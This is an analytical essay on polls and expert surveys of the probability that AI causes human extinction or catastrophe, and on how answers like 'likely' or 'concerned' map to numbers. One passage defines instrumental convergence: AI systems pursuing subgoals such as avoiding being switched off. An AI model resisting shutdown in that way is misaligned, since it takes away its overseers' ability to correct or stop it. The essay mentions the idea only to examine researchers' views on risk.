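These groups seem to differ in what worries them about AI as well as in how much they worry. The Extreme Alarm group had the highest concern and distrust but only middling doubts about AI driving, while the Moderate Skeptics were less concerned in general but very doubtful about AI driving. The study covered attitudes to AI risk in general, so its 29% is not the share of Americans who expect extinction. The method can also split a smooth range of opinion into groups, much as a clothing company divides people into small, medium and large.

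American liberals and conservatives now differ more in their concern about AI ending humanity than they did three years ago. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. These figures don't show whether the two groups form separate clusters when they estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

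To settle the matter, a pollster would have to survey the same people more than once, using different response scales. People who really dismiss the risk should stay near the bottom when they can choose 1 in a million instead of typing a percentage, and people who are convinced should stay near the top. Those who are unsure should change their answers a lot. If everyone's answers moved about equally on the log-odds scale, a single population would be the better explanation. The pollster should also ask people who say 0 whether they mean "impossible" or "very unlikely", and people who say 50 whether they mean even odds or "I don't know". LEAP already surveys the same members of the public repeatedly, so it could do this with a few extra questions.

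## Can answers such as "likely" or "concerned" be read as probabilities?

Most polls about AI and human survival ask people to pick a word instead of a number. For example, on 13–15 September 2026 the pollster Public First asked 2,064 US adults, on behalf of the news site Politico, about the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this outcome "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

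Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Such harm could be much less severe than extinction, since an accident that hurt a few people would count.

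Other pollsters use the word "likely". In October 2025, 53% of the 1,770 adults surveyed by Yahoo/YouGov (2025) said AI was likely to destroy humanity. About seven months later, only 27% of the voters in Jain's poll called extinction from AI likely. Opinion probably didn't change that much in between, so the gap between two such similar questions suggests that the share who say "likely" depends heavily on the exact wording and the answer options.

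A July 2023 poll shows how the answers on offer can affect the results. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, had YouGov ask 1,001 voters whether AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until 2024) reports that 28% answered "extremely likely", 25% "very likely", 33% "somewhat likely" and 7% "not at all likely". A voter who thought the chance was 5% had to choose between "somewhat likely" and "not at all likely", and "somewhat likely" was closer. So the 86% who said "likely" include an unknown number of people who thought a catastrophe was improbable.

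The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". People who expect proper safeguards could agree without expecting the harm.

| Poll | Date | Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
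| Public First for Politico | September 2026 | Advanced AI destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | AI destroying humanity | 53% likely |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | Significant harm to humanity from advanced AI without safeguards | Half very likely |
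| AI Policy Institute/YouGov | July 2023 | AI accidentally causing a catastrophic event | 28% extremely likely, 25% very, 33% somewhat, 7% not at all |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | AI extinction within 10 and within 50 years | 9% and 22% at least moderately likely |
| YouGov | April 2023 | AI ending the human race, no deadline | 44% at least somewhat likely; 46% at least somewhat concerned |

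### "Concerned" and "risk"

Concern is a poor measure of probability because it also depends on other things. People who say they are concerned about AI ending the human race might mean that they think it is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they feel anxious about it (Elsey and Moss, 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*). Similarly, a nervous flyer can be very concerned about a crash while knowing that the plane will almost certainly land safely.

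In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 US citizens how likely nine possible causes were to lead to extinction, and how concerned they were about each. For AI, 44% said extinction was at least somewhat likely and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. For an act of God, 62% said it was at least somewhat likely but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned. Perhaps believers who expect God to end the world see no reason to be upset about it. The match for AI may therefore be a coincidence, and we can't assume that people's concern in other polls reflects how likely they think something is.

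People who tell a pollster they are concerned may not think about the subject much otherwise. In the same month as the YouGov poll, Rethink Priorities asked Americans how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, including on their own lives. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all. Worry was also more closely associated with expecting AI to do net harm than with expecting extinction.

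"Risk" has a similar problem, because in everyday English it covers both how probable something is and how bad it would be. Few people would call a 2% chance of rain a significant risk, but almost everyone would call a 2% chance of a bridge collapsing under them significant. Someone who thinks there is a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction could reasonably tell Politico's pollster that the risk is significant.

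Even "almost certain" doesn't necessarily mean that a person expects a catastrophe. Landymore describes the 17% as almost certain that AI "could" wipe us all out. A person can be almost certain that a technology has the power to kill everyone, as many people are about nuclear weapons, and still doubt that it will. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" is weaker still, because something can threaten human survival without ending it.

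### What "likely" means to different people

Psychologists have studied words like "likely" for decades, partly because governments depend on them. Intelligence analysts tend to write that an attack is "likely" rather than that it has a 70% chance, so readers have to guess what probability they mean. NATO tried to fix this by defining "likely" as a probability of 60% to 90% and "even chance" as 40% to 60%.

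Such definitions don't work very well. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviews many experiments in which people differed widely over the number a given word stood for. People often gave numbers outside the official range even when they had the table of definitions. In their own experiment, Mandel and Irwin showed 1,202 Canadians and Americans intelligence assessments about 1,000 threatened people, half of whom might be saved or lost. The assessments gave the probability in words, as a range of numbers, or as both. With words alone, participants' interpretations agreed less with NATO's scale, and participants were worse at telling low probabilities from high ones.

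Participants who saw only words were more likely to answer 50% than those who saw numbers, so a pollster can't avoid a surplus of "fifty-fifty" answers just by dropping the percentage box.

Adding a word to a number can even make people understand the number less well. Mandel and Irwin describe a 2016 study by Knapp and colleagues in which some people read that a risk of a cancer treatment was "up to 1 in 10", while others read the same figure with a word such as "common" attached. Both groups overestimated the risks, but the group that saw the word overestimated them far more.

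The probability a word conveys also depends on the event it describes, including how common and how severe such events are. A "likely" snowfall in January suggests a higher probability than a "likely" snowfall in May. In two studies that Mandel and Irwin cite, people distinguished more sharply between high and low probability words when the words described a success or another favourable result. If that holds for extinction, respondents may see less difference between "likely" and "unlikely" than they would for a favourable event.

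In these experiments, people mostly saw a word and said what number it meant, whereas poll respondents start with a vague belief and look for a word to fit it. Respondents also see the whole list of answers, so they may choose partly by position, picking "somewhat likely" because it feels comfortably near the middle. I expect this to make the words even less precise, since poll respondents get no definitions.

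### Too many likely ends of the world

The April 2023 YouGov poll is good evidence that Americans don't reserve "likely" for chances above 50%. In it, 70% of respondents called nuclear weapons an at least somewhat likely cause of extinction, 44% said the same of AI, 36% of a global inability to have children and 25% of an alien invasion. These shares add up to 175%, so the average respondent called 1.75 of the four causes likely.

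Humanity can die out only once, so if the four causes are separate, at most one of them can have a probability above 50%. A consistent person who used "likely" to mean "more likely than not" would therefore call at most one cause likely. So at least 75 of every 175 "likely" answers, or 43%, must either have meant a chance of 50% or less or have come from people with inconsistent beliefs. In either case, the answers can't be read as probabilities above 50%.

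Without AI, the other three causes still add up to 131%, so the total exceeds 100% even if AI overlaps with them, for example because it might wipe us out by launching nuclear weapons. The calculation also leaves out world war (67%), which overlaps with nuclear weapons, and an act of God (62%), which could presumably involve any of the other causes.

The same poll asked about the end of humanity from any cause, and 51% thought it at least somewhat likely within 1,000 years. That is well below the 70% for nuclear weapons alone. The question about nuclear weapons had no deadline, so the two answers don't strictly contradict each other, but probably few people were thinking of a nuclear war more than 1,000 years away.

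The results for concern had the same pattern. 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 46% were concerned about AI causing it and 66% about nuclear weapons causing it. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event to be more probable than a broader one that includes it. AI is a technology, yet in a separate YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly fewer than had been concerned about AI in 2023.

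### The same views in words and numbers

Public First's earlier poll, from March 2023, asked about both concern and probability. AI Impacts reports that 56% of its 2,052 respondents were worried about AI over the next 50 years, and 28% thought there was a real risk that it could lead to a breakdown of civilisation. When respondents chose from six probabilities of AI causing extinction within 100 years, the median answer was 1%. The questions covered different outcomes, so people could consistently worry about AI and give extinction a 1% chance. Still, a headline about the 56% would give a very different impression from one about the 1%.

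The two Rethink Priorities polls of 2023 conflict much less than they seem to. In April, most people said AI extinction was "not at all likely" or "only slightly likely", and "not at all likely" was the most common answer. In June, the median estimate of its probability by 2100 was 15%. But the April questions covered only the next 10 and 50 years. At a constant yearly risk, 15% by 2100 means about 10% within 50 years and 2% within 10. In conversation, at least, it is normal to call a 10% chance "only slightly likely" and a 2% chance "not at all likely".

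It is also hard to infer probabilities from the words politicians use. In 2023 Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of it ending in disaster for humanity at about 15%. Most people who heard only "optimist" would have guessed a much lower number. In a poll with verbal answers, she could have chosen "unlikely" and been counted among the unworried, although her estimate matched the median American's that June.

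### What a majority can tell us

Most people can call AI extinction "likely" even if the median estimate is far below 50%. Suppose the public's estimates follow the bell curve on the log-odds scale that roughly fits the June 2023 poll, with a median of 15%. Then 53% of people would call AI extinction likely, as in the Yahoo/YouGov poll, if they used the word for any chance above about 13%. A cut-off of about 20% would produce the 44% in YouGov's April 2023 poll. Rethink Priorities' 22% for the next 50 years would fit if people started saying "moderately likely" at about a third, which seems a natural cut-off for that phrase.

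These cut-offs are rough. YouGov set no deadline, and estimates may have changed since 2023. But the cut-offs show that the verbal and numerical polls don't necessarily disagree much.

The Politico result is harder to reconcile with the June 2023 curve. Counting down from the most alarmed answer, the middle respondent is in the "moderate" group, which is compatible with a median of 15% or even 8%. But on the curve only about 3% of people would give a probability above 90%, whereas 17% told Public First that it was almost certain. Either many more people have become convinced since then, or many of the 17% meant that AI could destroy humanity rather than that it will. If all 17% meant at least 90%, the mean would be at least 15% even if everyone else had answered zero.

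When most respondents answer "likely" or "concerned", the safest conclusion is that most people think the outcome is possible. YouGov's April 2023 poll supports this directly, since only 10% said it was impossible for AI to end the human race. A pollster would need numerical answers with a median above 50% to claim that the typical American thinks extinction is more likely than not.

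## What probability do AI researchers and forecasters give?

The best-known estimates are ESPAI's median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, and the XPT's medians of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters for extinction caused by AI by 2100. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field. ESPAI surveyed researchers in October 2023, and the XPT's forecasters finished in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

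Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the 2024 results as "coming soon".

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is a view about policy, which people can hold because they worry about jobs or misinformation rather than catastrophe. It may still reflect a change in opinion since 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked researchers which speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 35% chose a slower speed than the current one, while 38% chose a faster one.

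### What AI researchers answered in 2023

Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. To test whether payment would raise the response rate, they offered one small group $50 and another nothing. The group offered $50 responded much more often, so Grace and colleagues offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes.

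Each respondent got one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction or disempowerment. Everyone also got the broader question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task.

| Outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
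| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming the machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The median probability researchers gave for extinction caused by losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction caused by AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because the first outcome is a case of the second and can't be more probable. No individual researcher was inconsistent, since each saw only one version of the question. But the means also differ by 3.2 points, a gap that would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern. Perhaps people find a danger easier to imagine when the question describes how it would come about.

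A small difference in answers was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%. The share of researchers who gave 10% or more was 47% for the first question and 51% for the second. Researchers seem to favor round numbers as much as the public does, so the median can jump straight from 5% to 10%.

The mean of 9% in the last row is also surprisingly low. An "extremely bad" outcome is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, and the question assumed that the machines would exist, so the answers should if anything have been higher. They may have been lower because people had to divide 100% among five outcomes. Someone who would otherwise have written 60% for extinction may have chosen a smaller number after considering how much to leave for the good outcomes.

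The researchers disagree far more than these medians suggest. Answers to the first question ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. For the AI models that Kauk asked, the middle 90% of answers fell between only 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. A person who asks a chatbot what experts think may therefore wrongly conclude that they agree.

Grace and colleagues found that 68% of the researchers they surveyed thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. About one in ten of all the researchers surveyed gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 25% chance.

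The answers show no clear trend. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the last two surveys, the mean for those outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the first extinction question rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. Researchers did not become more worried over that period, even though they brought forward the date by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task, from 2060 to 2047.

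AI Impacts acknowledges that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the 5%, because some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments.

Although many AI researchers see a real danger, 55% of the 671 whom Grace and colleagues asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research.

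### Did worried researchers answer more often?

The most common objection to ESPAI is that 85% of the people contacted didn't take part. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that many AI researchers aren't concerned about the risks, so they may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

The objection matters because a fairly modest difference between researchers who answered and those who didn't could put the median for all researchers under 5%. Among those who answered, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more. The overall median would fall below 5% if less than about 49% of the 85% who didn't answer held that view. It would take a much larger difference to bring the median down to a fraction of a percent.

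AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't tell that there would be questions about extinction. It adds that about 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but extinction first came up on the third page, and many of them probably never got that far. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, which suggests that few people left out of annoyance at the extinction questions.

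AI safety researchers were probably more likely than others to take part, as AI Impacts admits, but there weren't enough of them to produce the result. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If all of them had given the highest answers in the survey, removing them would move the median to the answer at about the 45th percentile of the original responses. That answer would still be at least 5%, because only 42% of respondents answered below 5%. AI Impacts also found a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment among respondents who had thought about the subject a little or very little.

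Grace and colleagues then used public information to compare a random sample of 369 respondents with 589 people who didn't respond. People in industry and people with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to respond, but neither group's answers differed much from the rest. Women were also less likely to respond and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of both samples. Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and those who had studied there as undergraduates gave a higher median, 10%, so the overall figure might have been higher if more of them had taken part.

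These replies are a good answer to the idea that a few committed people produced the 5%. But people who ignore such surveys may still be less worried in ways that citation counts don't reveal. In 2024 Grace added a link where people could explain why they had declined. Only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent what they expected such research to lead to, such as attention to long-term risks at the expense of other problems. That is too few people to estimate anything from, but it confirms that some decline because of their opinions.

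### What the XPT's forecasters answered

For the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute had a much smaller group work on their forecasts from June to October 2022, rather than collecting quick answers from thousands of people. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then joined mixed teams. The institute rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, accurate predictions of other participants' answers to the long-run questions, and explanations that persuaded others.

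After months of debate, the experts and superforecasters had barely persuaded each other, and the experts remained much more worried about AI. This is odd if both sides were reasoning well, because people who share all their evidence and respect each other's judgment should usually move closer together. The rewards may have been too weak, since nobody could be paid in 2022 for being right about 2100. Or the two sides may have started from such different assumptions about technology that a few months of debate weren't enough to reconcile them.

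Grace and colleagues give the final median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 for each kind of expert. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which show how much each median might have varied if a different sample of similar people had been asked.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
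| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The AI experts' interval is wide enough to overlap with the superforecasters'. With only 29 AI experts, replacing a few of them could have changed their median a lot. The gap between the superforecasters and the nuclear and biological experts is smaller but better established, because those intervals don't overlap.

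The experts on nuclear war and pandemics gave a figure about five times as high as the superforecasters'. Specialists often exaggerate the importance of their own subject, but that can't explain this gap, because AI isn't these experts' field. They may share other habits of thought with the AI experts, though, since thinking about disasters is their job too.

The median probability of an AI catastrophe was 12% among the AI experts and 2.13% among the superforecasters. Dividing each group's extinction median by these figures gives a rough estimate of how often they think such a catastrophe would end in extinction: about 25% of the time for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. These estimates are fairly close, so the groups disagree mostly about whether AI will kill a large part of humanity at all, and much less about whether anybody would survive.

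Superforecasters sometimes give bad outcomes from AI a higher probability than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute found that in LEAP's ninth round, superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% to an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts.

### How accurate have they been?

The superforecasters did no better than the experts on the 38 resolved XPT questions that the institute reviewed in 2025. That weakens the main argument for preferring their 0.38% to the experts' 3%, which is based on their record on short-run questions.

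Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters were further off. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, almost four times as high. This is only one question, though, and the superforecasters did well enough on other subjects to make up the difference.

Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but that doesn't necessarily mean their estimates of AI extinction are too low as well. The two errors would probably go together if danger grows with ability. However, a forecast for 2100 depends less on whether AI reaches a certain level in 2025 or 2032 than on what happens afterwards, such as whether people can control it and whether they can stop a disaster that has begun. None of the 38 questions tested judgment about that. A superforecaster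 who was wrong about the Olympiad could say, without contradiction, that powerful AI will come sooner than expected and still almost certainly won't kill everyone.

Another group of forecasters did better on AI progress. The forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected machines to outperform humans at every task fairly soon, and half expected it by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts for 2025 on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate, so people can be very worried about AI and still judge its near-term progress well. This accuracy is only weak evidence that their estimates of extremely bad outcomes are right, just as the superforecasters' mistake about the Olympiad is only weak evidence that their 0.38% is wrong.

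### Why there is no single expert view

The answer depends a lot on which experts are asked. Grace and colleagues describe a 2019 survey of 524 researchers from two of the conferences ESPAI covered. The median probability they gave for extremely bad outcomes was 2%, less than half of ESPAI's. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers who study language, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where we will end up with AI and 17% were pessimistic.

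These results are less contradictory than they sound. A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance, call a nuclear-scale catastrophe implausible because 5% seems too low to count as plausible, and still be optimistic overall. But a journalist could honestly report a different expert view depending on which survey they chose.

Experts' estimates also depend on what they assume people will do about the danger. Experts in the MIT study gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance each of catastrophic outcomes if business continues as usual, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When they assumed practical precautions instead, the number fell to five. ESPAI and the XPT didn't specify either scenario, so two researchers who agree about the technology could give very different numbers because one trusts governments more.

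#### Ties to effective altruism

In the XPT, 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Critics therefore suspect that the experts' figure partly reflects a social circle in which people repeat each other's numbers.

The belief may also lead to membership. Someone who studies AI and concludes that it could kill everyone has a good reason to visit one of the few communities that take the idea seriously. We can't tell from the 42% which came first. ESPAI shows more directly that people can arrive at an estimate of a few percent without belonging to the movement. It recruited people because they had published papers, and found a median of 5% even among those who had hardly thought about the subject. That figure includes disempowerment and has no deadline, so it doesn't confirm the XPT's 3%.

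The superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned their title by answering short-run questions, for which "things will mostly stay as they are" is usually a good answer. The habit of expecting little change may make them too confident about a technology with no precedent, or it may be something useful that the experts lack.

#### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Some safety researchers think that many AI experts are unconcerned because they have never come across the arguments. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading AI conference, and got 111 responses. Field asked how well they knew certain concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements, but didn't ask for probabilities.

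One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. It is central to many arguments that AI could be dangerous without anyone intending it. 63% of the respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew such concepts were less likely to be sceptical. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

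Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the link was weak. The correlation was -0.23, so familiarity is associated with only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Safety researchers, who were 9% of the sample, may account for much of the link, because they knew the concepts best and were by far the least likely to call the risks overstated. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that also funded the study.

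It is also unclear whether learning the concepts makes people worry or whether worried people are more likely to learn them. Field had respondents read a short text, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and then asked for their opinions again. Their answers barely changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people completed this part, but the result doesn't suggest that one good explanation would change most sceptics' minds.

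ESPAI found a similar pattern, with a median for extinction or disempowerment of 9% among researchers who had thought a lot about it and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues point out the same difficulty, which is that thinking about a subject presumably improves people's predictions, but people may also think about it because they are already concerned.

Field concludes that experts divide into those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see it as an agent that people may not be able to control. The division isn't very clean. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, since someone who thinks the probability is near 5% could be concerned about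 it and still think that colleagues who say 50% are overstating it.

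## How far apart are the groups when they answer the same question?

Most estimates from the public and from experts come from separate surveys, with different outcomes and deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute has put the same questions to the public, experts and superforecasters in both the XPT and LEAP. In the XPT, the public's median probability of extinction from AI fell between the medians of experts and superforecasters. In LEAP, the public gave a much lower probability than either group to an AI disaster smaller than extinction.

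### A catastrophe and a smaller disaster

LEAP's ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panel members estimated the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within any five-year period, once for catastrophes directly caused by AI and once for catastrophes from any source. They gave separate estimates for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

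| Experts' median for an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts' medians were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 when the question specified no scenario.

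Even the estimate for rapid progress is below the 12% by 2100 that the XPT's much smaller group of AI experts had given.

LEAP's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any source by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid. The institute also divided each expert's estimate for AI by the same expert's estimate for all sources. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. If the 2% estimate for AI in the slow scenario is about 30% of the total, the total is near 7%. Dangers other than AI would then account for about 5 percentage points in both scenarios. This calculation is rough because medians don't have to add up, but it suggests that experts expect rapid progress to increase the danger from AI without changing the other dangers much.

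In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it gives governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents. Some expected protective rules to follow before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

They also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Forecasters who attributed much of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. So two people could agree on how likely an engineered pandemic is and how much AI would help its makers, but still give different answers because only one would count it as an AI catastrophe.

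The institute's write-up compares all three groups' forecasts for a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median forecast was 35% for the public, 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying each group's median by the 50% figure gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035 for experts and 35% for superforecasters, which is about the chance the public gives for 2050.

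Forecasters most often expected the disaster to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people using AI as a weapon. All of these could happen without an AI that wants to harm anyone or escapes human control.

The public's 35% is surprisingly low compared with the polls that asked for answers in words. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told Yahoo/YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity. Anyone who thinks that will probably happen by 2050 should think it at least as probable that AI will kill 50 people by then. The samples were different and Yahoo/YouGov's question had no deadline, but the contrast is another reason to doubt that people who say "likely" mean more than 50%.

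Experts and superforecasters agreed on some other questions in this wave. Both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released them. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. Experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

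### Whether AI will do more good than harm

A month earlier, in its eighth wave, LEAP had asked the same panel how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 42% of the public expected a somewhat or very positive impact, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

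Superforecasters were therefore the most positive about AI overall and also the most likely to expect a deadly AI event. These views are compatible, just as most people would say that cars have done more good than harm even though they kill more than a million people a year. In the tenth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the forecasts for a world of rapid progress included a ten-year jump in life expectancy.

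The gap between experts and the public varied by subject. About 73% of experts and 49% of the public thought AI would make people better at solving problems. On making difficult decisions, 58% of experts expected people to improve, compared with 37% of the public, while 39% of the public expected people to get worse. But about two-thirds of both groups expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with only 51% of superforecasters.

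The groups also differed on how important AI will be. They rated its likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by how much they change society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The average expected level was 7.25 for the public, 7.89 for superforecasters and 8.06 for experts. Panel members had answered the same question nine months earlier. Since then, the average had risen by 0.07 for the public, 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, so the gap between superforecasters and the public had doubled.

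The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, also surveyed the public and AI experts, and published the results in 2025. It asked about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years, and 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected a positive impact. LEAP asked a similar question, so Pew's survey is a useful check on it. But Pew didn't ask for a probability of extinction, and as Murphy and colleagues point out, it asked for opinions rather than forecasts that someone could later verify.

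The two expert figures are almost the same, but LEAP's public was 25 percentage points more positive than Pew's. The date of Pew's survey, 2024, and small differences in the answer options may explain some of this. LEAP's public panel is also unusually committed, since its members agreed to answer questions about AI every month. Pew uses a standing panel recruited at random and aims to keep its surveys to 10 or 15 minutes. The gap between experts and ordinary Americans may therefore be closer to Pew's 39 points than to LEAP's 15.

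On subjects further from catastrophe, Karger and Kuusela (2026) compared how experts and the public expect AI to affect the economy and which policies they would support, such as a job guarantee or a universal basic income.

### What college graduates answered in 2022

The XPT's public sample, college graduates mostly from the UK and the US, answered some of the tournament's questions. Their median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. For extinction from any cause, the public sample's median was 5%, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the XPT's experts.

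On both questions, ordinary graduates were much closer to the experts than the superforecasters were. AI accounts for about two-fifths of the total extinction risk in the graduates' and superforecasters' medians, and about half in the experts'. But the graduates' estimates were close to the experts' only when the institute asked for percentages. When it asked for odds instead, the graduates' estimates fell to tiny fractions.

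The institute also asked all three groups what year humanity would die out. The median answer was 2500 for the public, 6261 for experts and the year 15,000 for superforecasters, according to a summary Williams wrote with the institute. Experts and superforecasters were extremely uncertain, and the experts' 90% range ran from 2080 to the year 4,750,000.

Unlike the estimates for 2100, these dates suggest how each group expects the risk to change after that year. If the yearly risk of extinction stayed constant, a 6% chance by 2100 would grow to 50% around the year 2900, and a 1% chance would do so around 7400. Experts and superforecasters gave much later dates, so they seem to expect the danger to shrink if humanity gets through this century. Some of them argued for this explicitly, calling it the "time of perils" hypothesis. The public's 5% chance by 2100 would reach 50% around 3080 at a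 constant yearly risk, but its median answer was 2500. Taken literally, this means the public expects the danger to grow after 2100.

It may be a mistake to take the public's answer about extinction literally. A reader of Williams's summary suggested that people heard the word "extinction", imagined a way it could happen and named a year for it, without considering how likely it was. The public's answer to a related question supports this. The median respondent said 9 billion when asked how many more humans would ever be born. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, the world would reach that total in about 69 years, centuries before 2500. Williams notes that 9 billion seems too low even if birth rates fall sharply. It is close to the number of people alive today, so some respondents may have answered a different question.

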